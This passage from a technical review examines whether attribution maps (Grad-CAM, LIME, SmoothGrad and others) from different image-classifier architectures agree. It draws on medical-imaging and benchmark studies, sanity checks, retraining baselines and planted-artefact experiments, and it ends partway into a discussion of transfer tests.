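They made the attribution maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion called multiscale pixel masking. Masking blacks out squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel in turn and records the average fall in the predicted rating. This takes about two hours per image for all 60 models, so they compared architectures using one model of each.

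For Grad-CAM and LIME, they could measure how similar the ten maps from a single architecture were. The table gives the average correlation between those maps and the average overlap (IoU) of their highest-scoring 5%.

| Network | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, overlap | LIME, correlation | LIME, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
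| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Re Depaolini and Hasson compared architectures with these two methods by averaging each network's ten maps of an image and correlating the averages. Agreement was much lower. With Grad-CAM, the correlations between ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B3 and Barlow Twins were positive but moderate at best, and the two VGGs' maps differed from those of the other four. With LIME, the correlations were low overall. With pixel masking, they were close to zero for every pair except VGG-16 and VGG-19, which reached 0.35. Agreement varied a lot around these averages, since some images had similar maps from every network and others had maps with little in common.

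Re Depaolini and Hasson see this as an example of the *Rashomon effect*, in which many models fit the data about equally well while using different features. Another of their results supports this without relying on attribution maps. The averaged predictions of all 60 models correlated with people's ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.64 for Barlow Twins, the best single architecture in the same experiment. Some improvement is expected because averaging cancels random errors. But the ten Barlow Twins models already made very similar predictions (correlated at about 0.91), so averaging those ten alone should raise 0.64 only to about 0.67. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from differences between the architectures.

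### What the frozen networks can't show

The high figures in the table come from ten versions of one frozen network, so the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines were identical and only their weights could vary. A correlation of 0.99 shows that the ten heads used the same features in nearly the same way. It doesn't show that ten separately trained ResNets would produce the same map, as Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge, so the figures are not a proper retraining baseline.

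The baseline can be far lower when more of the network changes between runs. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found median correlations between 0 and 0.25 for most methods in VGG19 and InceptionV3 networks trained on different parts of a glaucoma dataset. If the authenticity networks had a similar baseline, a moderate correlation between architectures would no longer suggest disagreement.

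Freezing also prevented the networks from learning new filters for the cues in this dataset. The six networks could use only the filters from their earlier training, which may differ between networks. In most of the planted-artefact experiments, by contrast, each network could adjust all its filters to detect the cue, and all the networks relied on it. The disagreement among the frozen networks is therefore weak evidence about what fully trained networks would do with the same images.

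The small amount of data adds to the problem, since each head had between about 520,000 and 1.2 million adjustable weights but only around 950 training images. Such a head can fit its training images in many ways, so more data might have made the networks more alike. The comparisons of maps also used fewer than 140 test images. The predictions were only moderately accurate, so two networks may have rated the same image quite differently, in which case their maps would probably differ too.

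Part of the gap between the VGGs and the other networks may come from VGG's finer Grad-CAM grid, which would make its maps look different even if all six networks relied on the same parts of the picture. The grid can't explain the results with pixel masking or LIME, because neither method uses the network's internal grid. The two VGGs were still the most similar pair with both methods.

### Two VGGs that followed image quality

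People's ratings of authenticity and quality were strongly correlated in this dataset (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by detecting only quality. Such a network would be using quality as a *proxy* for authenticity, and would fail on a technically excellent picture that is obviously fake.

To find out which networks did this, Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated the partial correlation between predictions and authenticity, which removes the part of each that quality explains.

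| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Partial correlation with authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

A rough calculation shows why the VGGs' partial correlations are so low. VGG-16's predictions correlated with quality at 0.61, and quality correlated with authenticity at 0.84. If VGG-16 had detected nothing relevant except quality, its predictions would have correlated with authenticity at about 0.61 × 0.84 = 0.51. The actual correlation was 0.54, only slightly higher. For Barlow Twins, the same calculation gives 0.50, well below the actual 0.62.

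VGG-16 and VGG-19, the two networks with the most similar masking maps, were also the two that predicted authenticity almost entirely through quality. Networks that rely on the same proxy can produce similar maps as easily as networks that rely on the right evidence. A researcher who had tested only these two networks would have found that they predicted the ratings about equally well and that their maps agreed to some extent. She might have wrongly concluded that the highlighted regions are what makes a picture look authentic.

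It is much less certain that the shared proxy *caused* the agreement. VGG-19 is VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers, and both networks learned their filters from ImageNet, so they might have produced similar maps on any task. The comparison also covers only one pair of networks.

A shared proxy may not be enough to make maps alike. DenseNet-161's predictions were at least as closely correlated with quality as either VGG's (0.65, compared with 0.61 and 0.63), yet its masking maps had almost nothing in common with theirs. Networks could all follow quality but each detect it in a different place, because it can show in a blurred background, a distorted hand or the texture of the whole picture. The same could happen with artefacts that affect a whole image, such as traces of compression.

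The evidence that the VGGs used picture quality is only a correlation. To show that the networks rely on quality, someone would have to change the quality of a picture, for instance by blurring it slightly, and measure how each network's rating changed. If all six networks' ratings fell by similar amounts, the networks would share the proxy even if their maps looked very different.

### X-rays

Medical researchers have made similar comparisons with fine-tuned networks. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two InceptionV3 networks and a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, using one collection labelled for pneumothorax and another for pneumonia. They call the similarity between the two InceptionV3 networks' maps repeatability, and the similarity between an InceptionV3's maps and the DenseNet's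 reproducibility. Repeatability gives a baseline for how similar maps are when the same architecture is retrained, though it rests on a single pair of networks.

They measured both with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. It is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structural similarity. Of the eight attribution methods they tried, XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image, gave the most similar maps, and SmoothGrad's were among the least similar.

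| Method and disease | Two InceptionV3 networks | InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 |

On the pneumonia images, all eight methods gave more similar maps for two Inceptions than for an Inception and a DenseNet. On the pneumothorax images, five methods did so, but SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients showed the opposite. The choice of method affected similarity far more than the choice of architecture did. Maps from an Inception and a DenseNet had a similarity of 0.754 with XRAI, while maps from two Inceptions had a similarity of only 0.270 with SmoothGrad.

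XRAI's maps changed too little when the team replaced the trained weights with random ones. Part of their high similarity may therefore come from the method and the X-ray rather than from the networks, so high similarity doesn't mean that XRAI is the better guide to what the networks share.

Arun and colleagues note that different models need not have the same explanation, but they consider it ideal for a map to be fairly robust to changes of architecture. Such robustness isn't always desirable in a study of artefacts. If an Inception relied on the metal token and a DenseNet on the lungs, a good method should give them different maps. A low similarity score may therefore mean that the method is unreliable or that the networks rely on different features, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

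### Brain scans

In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that differ much more in design, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The team took versions of both that were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Each network received a single slice from the middle of a brain scan, and the team trained separate networks for axial (horizontal), coronal (dividing front from back) and sagittal (dividing left from right) slices.

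For every method, they averaged the maps of all the people a network classified as having Alzheimer's disease and kept the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. They then used the Dice coefficient to compare the ResNet's pixels with the transformer's. Two random selections of 10% of the pixels would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.1.

On coronal slices, the two networks' maps overlapped substantially with two of the nine methods that worked for both. The Dice coefficient was 0.67 with LIME and 0.64 with backpropagation, the plain gradient method. With LIME, about half of the pixels highlighted in either map were highlighted in both (an IoU of 0.5). On sagittal slices, there was little or no overlap. Overlap was also generally low with Grad-CAM, perhaps because it was designed for CNNs and has to be adapted for a transformer.

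The difference between coronal and sagittal slices may reflect how much useful evidence each contains. Both networks had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients and on healthy people) of 75% to 79% on coronal slices, but only 66% to 69% on sagittal ones. Martin and colleagues suggest that this is because the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease damages early, is prominent in the coronal slices. A sagittal slice through the middle of the head runs between the two hippocampi. Different networks can be expected to highlight a region that contains strong evidence, but when the evidence is weak and widely spread, each may use a different part of it.

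Martin and colleagues argue that similar maps from several models and methods strengthen the case that the highlighted regions matter. A study of artefacts also needs to establish why they matter, and in this dataset the reason could be age rather than disease alone. In the training set, the people with Alzheimer's disease were older on average than the healthy people (73.5 versus 68.3 years), and fewer of them were women. The maps often highlighted the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, which grow with both age and dementia. Two networks that partly detected age could therefore highlight the same ventricles as two that detected only disease. Martin and colleagues mention this possibility, but think the same regions would probably appear even if the groups were the same age.

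### Blood cells

The most recent medical comparison provides the least evidence about agreement, because it compares architectures mainly by eye. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Efficiency, Robustness and Explainability in Deep Learning for Malaria Diagnosis*, fine-tuned three CNNs and a vision transformer to detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. All four had an average accuracy of about 96%. On an example cell, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 had similar Grad-CAM maps, with the highest scores near the centre of the image, where the parasite was. But ResNet-18's high scores were scattered over much of the image in its Integrated Gradients and SHAP maps.

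Kanamugire and Djoumessi's numerical tests compared different attribution methods on the same network, and one network's maps before and after adding noise to the image. They also tested whether revealing or covering the highest-scoring patches affected a network's confidence more than doing the same to random patches. All the methods passed this test on all three CNNs, so each network's maps contained some information about what that network used. But they did not test one network's map on another network, and they did not quantify the similarity between the maps of ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

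### Why the figures differ

The table lists the main numerical results together with what each study actually compared.

| Study and method | What the maps represent | Measure | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, LIME | one network and the average of 81 | cosine similarity | not measured | 0.59 to 0.85 for the five networks above |
| Re Depaolini and Hasson, Grad-CAM | averages of ten runs | correlation | 0.78 to 0.99 | moderate at best |
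| Re Depaolini and Hasson, masking | single runs | correlation | not measured | near 0, except for the VGGs (0.35) |
| Arun and colleagues, XRAI on pneumonia | single runs | SSIM | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Martin and colleagues, LIME on coronal slices | averages over patients | Dice, top 10% | not measured | 0.67 |

The numbers in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they are on different scales. For example, Li and colleagues reported a consensus score of 0.849 for DenseNet-161 with LIME but 0.038 with SmoothGrad, for which they used a different similarity formula. Yet DenseNet-161 ranked first among the five networks both times. Without a retraining baseline or a chance level on the same scale, a similarity of 0.7 could be high or low.

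The resolution of the maps also affects the figures. Suppose two networks respond to the same edge of a chest tube, but the bright line in one map is three pixels to the left of the line in the other. The lines may not overlap at all on maps that score every pixel, but they will usually fall in the same cells of a coarse Grad-CAM grid, so coarse maps tend to agree more. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that masking may have produced such low correlations partly because its maps are less smooth.

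Resolution can't be the whole explanation, since Martin and colleagues found high overlap with backpropagation, a fine-grained method, and little with Grad-CAM, a coarse one. Averaging over patients probably helped, because it smooths out fine details that vary from person to person. It would also hide an artefact that appears in only a few patients' scans.

Averaging can raise similarity scores even when the networks themselves are no more alike. Imagine m maps, all scaled to the same length, in which every pair has a cosine similarity of s. The similarity between one of these maps and the average of them all is

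√[(1 + (m − 1)s) / m].

With 81 maps and a pairwise similarity of 0.5, each map has a similarity of 0.71 to the average. A score of 0.85 against the average would correspond to a pairwise similarity of about 0.72. Li and colleagues combined their LIME maps in a slightly different way, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to their scores, but a consensus score will still usually overstate how similar two individual networks are.

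Averaging ten runs of each network before comparing architectures has a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose a single DenseNet-161 map and a single EfficientNet-B3 map have a correlation of 0.40. With the retraining figures from Re Depaolini and Hasson (0.78 and 0.85), averaging ten maps of each would raise this to about 0.48, because averaging reduces random variation. Comparing averaged maps shows what two architectures typically highlight, but it overstates how well the maps of any two trained networks would match. Re Depaolini and Hasson found low agreement with Grad-CAM and LIME despite the averaging, which makes that result more striking.

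Attribution maps from different networks can agree because objects tend to appear in similar positions, even if the networks use different features. Photographers usually put the bird near the middle of the picture, and the malaria images are each cropped to a single cell. As a baseline, Arun and colleagues averaged the boxes that experts had drawn around pneumonia in the training and validation X-rays, and used this average as the "map" for every test X-ray. It located the pneumonia better than seven of the eight attribution methods did. Two networks whose maps tended to highlight the usual places would therefore agree fairly often with each other and with the experts.

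To check whether two networks' maps agree only because X-rays share a layout, a researcher can compare one network's map of an X-ray with the other network's map of a different X-ray. If those maps are as similar as the two networks' maps of the same X-ray, the agreement comes from the layout. Arun and colleagues compared random pairs of maps in this way for their test with random weights, but not for comparing architectures. This check can't separate layout from an artefact that is always in the same place. If two networks both relied on a metal token that was always in the same corner, they would highlight that corner in every X-ray. To detect that reliance, the researcher would have to compare maps of the same X-rays with and without the token.

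## Checks on the attribution maps themselves

Comparing maps of the same X-ray with and without the token is useful only if the maps reflect what the networks have learned. Whatever two networks have learned, chance differences between training runs can make their maps less alike, and some attribution methods can make them more alike.

### Retraining the same network

In 2021, Watson and colleagues retrained several kinds of model, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training). To measure how alike the maps were, they tried to tell them apart. For each pair of runs, they made both models' maps of the test images and trained a logistic regression to name the model that each map came from. If it names the right model for a share M of the maps, the pair's separability is 2|M − 0.5|, and

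consistency = 1 − average separability over all pairs.

A consistency of 100% means that the classifier can only guess, and 0% means that it is always right.

For DenseNet-121 networks fine-tuned to detect oedema (excess fluid) in the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, consistency was 33% with SHAP, so the classifier identified the right network for about 83% of the maps. With Integrated Gradients, consistency was 17%. The paper's abstract contrasts the 33% with 94% for a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method that classifies an image by its similarity to certain training examples, but the SVM was trained on MNIST digits, not X-rays. Single neural networks trained on MNIST had a consistency of only 0% to 7%, so the gap is even wider when both kinds of model are trained on the same dataset. This gap is less surprising than it sounds, because training an SVM has a single best solution, so two runs on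 the same data should produce nearly the same model.

Two networks' maps can be nearly identical and still have a consistency near zero. For example, one network might always give a certain pixel in the black border a score of 0, while its retrained copy always gives that pixel 0.001. If the maps were otherwise identical, they would correlate almost perfectly, but a classifier could tell them apart every time by checking that pixel. Watson and colleagues also tried standard statistics for comparing two distributions of scores, but these have a similar weakness because they measure how much the distributions overlap, not how far apart they are.

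The measure can also miss large differences. For example, one network's maps might highlight the token in half of the X-rays and the lungs in the other half, while its copy's maps do the reverse. Both collections then contain the same mixture, so the classifier cannot tell them apart and consistency is close to 100%, even though the two networks' maps differ for every image.

Watson and colleagues conclude that retrained networks learn different features, including different spurious ones. On three X-rays, the SHAP maps of two DenseNets differed in the lungs and heart and also in the background. They considered whether poor maps could explain the differences, but two standard measures of map quality correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). Their argument still assumes that the maps are faithful to the networks, which those measures can't guarantee.

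*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), a glaucoma study, used a measure that is insensitive to such tiny differences. The team trained VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception (a relative of Inception) five times each, leaving out a different fifth of 591 photographs of the optic nerve each time. They divided each photograph into seven areas, six sectors of the optic disc and the background, and calculated the share of each map's brightest pixels in each area. They correlated these shares between networks over 148 test photographs.

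Retrained copies of ResNet50 and Xception had higher median correlations than the 0 to 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and some of their correlations exceeded 0.5. Networks of different architectures had an average correlation of about 0.125, even though they were trained on exactly the same photographs and the retrained copies were not, so architecture probably made a difference. For VGG19, however, 0.125 is about the correlation one would expect between two retrained copies.

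The team also compared each trained network's attribution maps with those of a copy with random weights. These correlations ranged from about -0.25 to 0.25. An average correlation of 0.125 between two trained networks is therefore not clearly higher than the procedure can produce when one network is untrained.

Low agreement between the maps of retrained copies doesn't necessarily mean the maps are faulty. The glaucoma team suggest that different areas of a photograph may contain redundant evidence, so two runs can use different areas and perform equally well. Artefacts can also be redundant. A hospital's X-rays may be recognisable from the token, the printed text or the texture of the tissue, and two DenseNets could each rely mainly on a different one of these.

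### Which randomness should the baseline include?

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effects of several kinds of chance in training. They trained groups of 100 models, using ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and MLPs on three tabular datasets. The models in a group differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training examples, only in their dropout, or in all three. From each group, the team kept the models whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best. They compared two models' maps only where both predicted the same class, and measured what share of the highest-scoring 5% to 25% of input features the maps had in common.

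Models with different initial weights generally had less similar maps than models that differed only in data order or dropout. Changing all three at once reduced similarity about as much as changing the initial weights alone. This pattern was clear on the tabular data but weaker on the images, and it was similar for all four attribution methods.

Apicella and colleagues can't say why the image results differed from the tabular ones, because they used different architectures for images and tables. They suggest that accidental matches are more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their members on average, whatever their size. They also suggest that convolutional networks learn similar basic features on every run, which seems more plausible, but they did not test this.

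Nearly equal accuracy also concealed a lot of disagreement about individual images. The CIFAR-10 networks were all right about 86% of the time, but for up to half of the test images, at least two of the networks in a group gave different answers. (One dissenter in a group of up to 100 is enough for an image to count.)

Given these results, the retrained copies in a baseline should start from different weights, because the networks being compared, such as a VGG and a ResNet, have layers of different shapes and can't share starting weights. This is easy to overlook in medical imaging, where two DenseNets may be fine-tuned from the same file of ImageNet weights. Their maps may then be more alike because of the shared starting point, which would make a VGG look more different than it is. Two DenseNets pretrained separately on ImageNet would provide a fairer baseline. The weak effect on images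 suggests that the error may be modest, but the study didn't include fine-tuned networks.

### Would an untrained network give the same map?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

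Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer of an Inception network had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of a bird photograph, the bird remained recognisable after the researchers had replaced the trained weights in several blocks of layers with random ones. The map's correlation with the original stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but if they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The choice of similarity measure can therefore decide whether a trained network and a largely random one seem to agree. The choice also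 matters for Grad-CAM, which passed overall. By SSIM, the measure that Arun and colleagues later used to compare architectures on X-rays, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Later researchers objected that the result depends on the images as well as on the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a trained network should too, so their maps can look alike even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem, because they often show a single object in the centre.

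Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of what is visible. In one task, they paired a small photograph from one group of classes (such as espresso or banana) with one from a second group (such as baboon or payphone). The correct label was always that of the photograph from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their example, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network. It highlighted both photographs for a ResNet18 with random weights and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

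So Guided Backpropagation sometimes depends on the network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that failing the original test is weak grounds for rejecting a method, and that a fairer version is so easy to pass that it doesn't show which methods are better. They show example maps but don't measure how similar the maps are. Their results also don't make Guided Backpropagation safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps of trained and untrained networks can still look alike. A chest X-ray with a token is more like their paired photographs than like an MNIST digit, because the token and the lungs are separate features and a map can highlight one more than the other.

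The glaucoma team's results also suggest that a method's reliability depends on the dataset. Guided Backpropagation passed the team's test with random weights. But when the team changed the labels of half the training images, which makes the labels useless in a two-class task, some networks' maps still resembled those of the properly trained networks. The median correlation was around 0.5 or higher for ResNet50 and Xception. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had the same problem, and the team dropped both methods before comparing architectures.

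### Why two networks can agree about edges

The methods that failed in 2018 produced maps that look like the output of an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network or any training. If an attribution method mostly does the same thing, its maps for any two networks will agree, because both maps largely reflect the image.

Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a very simple network. It slides a single 3×3 filter w over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of the output at pixel (i, j) is

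Σ a(i + k, j + l) · w(k, l), with k and l each running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on the pattern of ones and zeros in the nine positions around it.

Suppose an X-ray has a bright token on a plain dark background, and the filter's weights are random but have a positive sum. In any uniform area, the filter's result is the brightness times that sum, so it is positive both inside the token and in the background. All nine values of a are 1 in both places, and the gradient is the same. At the token's edge, the filter covers both bright and dark pixels, and its result may be negative in some positions. Where that happens, the values of a change and so does the gradient, so the map shows the token's outline even though the network has learned nothing about tokens. Adebayo and colleagues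 suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they don't prove it.

Multiplying by the image can also produce the same result. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by x − x₀, the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline's. This factor doesn't depend on the network. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the structure of the image dominated both products, especially when most of the image was black.

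Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying attributions by the input image. They randomised an Inception network layer by layer and compared its maps with the original network's. Without the multiplication, structural similarity (SSIM) was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer on. They recommend that users compare maps with and without the multiplication to find out how much of the structure comes from the image.

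With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels in an X-ray a score of zero for every network, because x − x₀ is zero there. If two networks both relied on a black artefact, such as a patch covering a patient's name, neither map could highlight the patch itself.

Attribution methods that respond to edges and brightness are a particular problem for studying artefacts. Many of the artefacts that people notice, such as metal tokens, printed text and copyright tags, have sharp outlines and strong contrast, so these methods will highlight them whether or not a network relies on them.

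### Networks whose reliance is known

Giving a network random weights shows what its attribution maps look like when it has learned nothing. A harder test compares networks that have learned the task equally well but differ in whether they rely on one artefact. Researchers need to plant the artefact to run this test.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted all the birds in a dataset onto a photograph of the sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. A small CNN trained on these composites correctly classified 97% of sky and bamboo images that contained no animals. The team compared the CNN's attribution maps with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background. For 13 of the 15 attribution methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) to this ideal was between 0.44 and 0.70, but for the other two it was below 0.08.

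A second ideal weighted the first by the method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored much higher against this ideal, between 0.78 and 0.98, but it was built partly from the output of the method being tested. VarGrad scored 0.98 against the second ideal and 0.075 against the first. Neither ideal is quite a known answer, because the 97% shows that the background was enough for the network, not that the network ignored the animals.

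In the same paper, the team also compared maps of a training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so maps can look alike even when two networks have learned different answers.

The background in those composites filled much of the image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested smaller cues, including a hospital tag reading "MGH". They added the tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained networks to estimate the stage of bone growth. They used a small CNN and a ResNet-50, and also tested knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

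Before looking at any maps, they measured each network's reliance with a spurious score, defined differently from the one Yang and colleagues used. They took untagged images that the network had not assigned to the tag's class, added the tag, and measured the percentage that the network then assigned to that class. A network counted as reliant if the score was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every class and every cue. The table gives the average SSIM between maps for the hand X-rays.

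| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network and ideal map, with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map, with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal network, with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and normal network, without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The ideal map here highlights only the tag. As expected, the reliant network's maps matched it best. But the normal network's maps also matched it moderately well, even though adding the tag hardly affected that network's answers. These false alarms were worse for the dog photographs. With the plain gradient, the normal network's maps matched the ideal better than the reliant network's did (0.76 compared with 0.71).

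The last two rows are the most relevant to cross-model agreement. They compare the same kinds of network on the same images, with the tag and without it. With three of the four methods, adding the tag made the two networks' maps more alike, even though only one network relied on it. On the knee X-rays and the dog photographs, this happened with all four methods. The tag's sharp outline probably made the maps more alike, though the study doesn't test this. A researcher who saw only the maps could easily conclude, wrongly, that both networks used the tag.

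SSIM over the whole image is not very sensitive to differences in a small tag, and the table doesn't include the similarity between two reliant networks. If that were 0.9, a score of 0.51 between a reliant and a normal network would still be useful evidence that they differ. The published averages also combine the small CNN and the ResNet-50, so they don't show whether false alarms are more common with one architecture.

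Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the last row that maps of untagged images can't reveal an unknown artefact. This seems right in practice, since these images have no tag to highlight. But three methods gave an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so their maps did differ between the reliant network and the normal one. Without a retraining baseline, we can't tell whether reliance on the tag caused the difference or whether two normal networks would have differed just as much.

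An artefact with no outline was harder to detect. All four methods were poor at revealing a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. They cite a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues that also found attribution methods ineffective for artefacts that are hard to see.

Human readers of the maps did not make up for these weaknesses. In the 2022 study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for a model that relied on an artefact was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible artefacts. Participants did better in the 2020 study, where the artefact was the whole image background. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for the model that relied on the background and 4 for a normal model, but some of the 54 participants still recommended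 the former.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less negative. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the user doesn't know the artefact, and argues that some methods may be able to detect it. Even if that is correct, a method that can distinguish a network that relies on the artefact from a normal one doesn't by itself show what a given level of agreement between a VGG's maps and a ResNet's means.

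### The controls a comparison needs

Suppose a VGG and a ResNet are trained on the same X-rays, and their attribution maps have a similarity of 0.60 in the region of the token. The table shows two invented sets of control results for this similarity score.

| Pair of networks | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| VGG and ResNet trained on the X-rays | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two ResNets with different starting weights | 0.65 | 0.90 |
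| VGG and ResNet with random weights | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| VGG and ResNet trained with the token placed at random | 0.15 | 0.58 |

In the first set, the VGG and the ResNet agree almost as much as two ResNets do, and far more than networks that have learned nothing about the token, so their maps probably reflect something both learned about it. In the second set, the image and the attribution method can account for nearly all of the same 0.60 score. Two ResNets also agree much more closely than a ResNet and a VGG do, so the score is, if anything, a sign that the networks differ.

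Agreement between the maps of retrained copies shows how much agreement is realistic. One pair of copies is too few, because agreement varies from pair to pair. Both architectures also need their own copies. In the glaucoma study, ResNet50's maps were more repeatable than VGG19's, so a baseline from ResNet50 alone would have set too high a standard for the comparison.

The random-weight networks show how much agreement comes from the image and the method. For fine-tuned networks, a researcher should also include copies trained on ImageNet but not on the X-rays, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their ResNet18. If the maps of those copies already agree about the token, that agreement can't come from the X-rays' labels.

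The *networks trained without the artefact* show whether the token attracts high scores merely because it is conspicuous. It is better to train them on images with randomly assigned tokens, which don't predict the diagnosis, than on images with no tokens, because a network that has never seen a token might respond to it as an unfamiliar object. The researcher should then add the token to test images and confirm that it barely changes these networks' outputs, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their normal networks.

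All the pairs must use the same test images, attribution method and similarity measure, because each can change the score more than the architecture does. The glaucoma study comes closest to this design, with retrained copies, networks with random weights and networks trained on scrambled labels for all four architectures. But nobody knew in advance which artefacts its photographs contained, so the team could not train networks on photographs without them.

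## Tests that carry a finding from one network to another

Even with all these controls, comparing maps can show only that two networks' high attribution scores fall in the same places. A *transfer test* measures how something derived from one network, such as the pixels its map ranks highest, affects another network. If covering the pixels ranked highest in a VGG's map also lowers a ResNet's pneumonia score, the ResNet's output depends on those pixels too.

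### How a transfer test works

The researcher computes network A's attribution map for an image and selects the highest-scoring pixels, say 10% of them, as a mask. In an *insertion* test, she shows network B only those pixels and fills the rest of the image with grey or a blur. In a *deletion* test, she covers those pixels and leaves the rest. She repeats this for many images and records B's accuracy or confidence.

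B's score with A's mask means little without comparisons. A random mask of the same size gives a baseline, and B's own mask shows roughly how well B can do with that many pixels. If B scores 20% with random pixels, 80% with its own and 70% with A's, then A's mask keeps most of what B needs. A mask from a retrained copy of B shows how much of the remaining gap could come from retraining alone.

Insertion and deletion can give different results. Suppose a VGG relies on the metal token, while a ResNet has learned to use either the token or the lungs. If the ResNet is given only the token, it may still predict pneumonia. If the researcher covers the token instead, the ResNet's prediction may hardly change, because it can still use the lungs. Insertion shows which cues are sufficient, but deletion is closer to the definition of reliance.

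### Five per cent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for very small sets of pixels on which a network stays confident. They trained a ResNet20, a ResNet18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until none were left. They kept the last 5% of pixels to be masked, about 50 per image, because these best support the network's answer.

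The networks classified these scattered pixels about as accurately as complete images. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8% on its own subsets and 95.2% on complete images. Four people averaged 19.2% on subsets of this kind.

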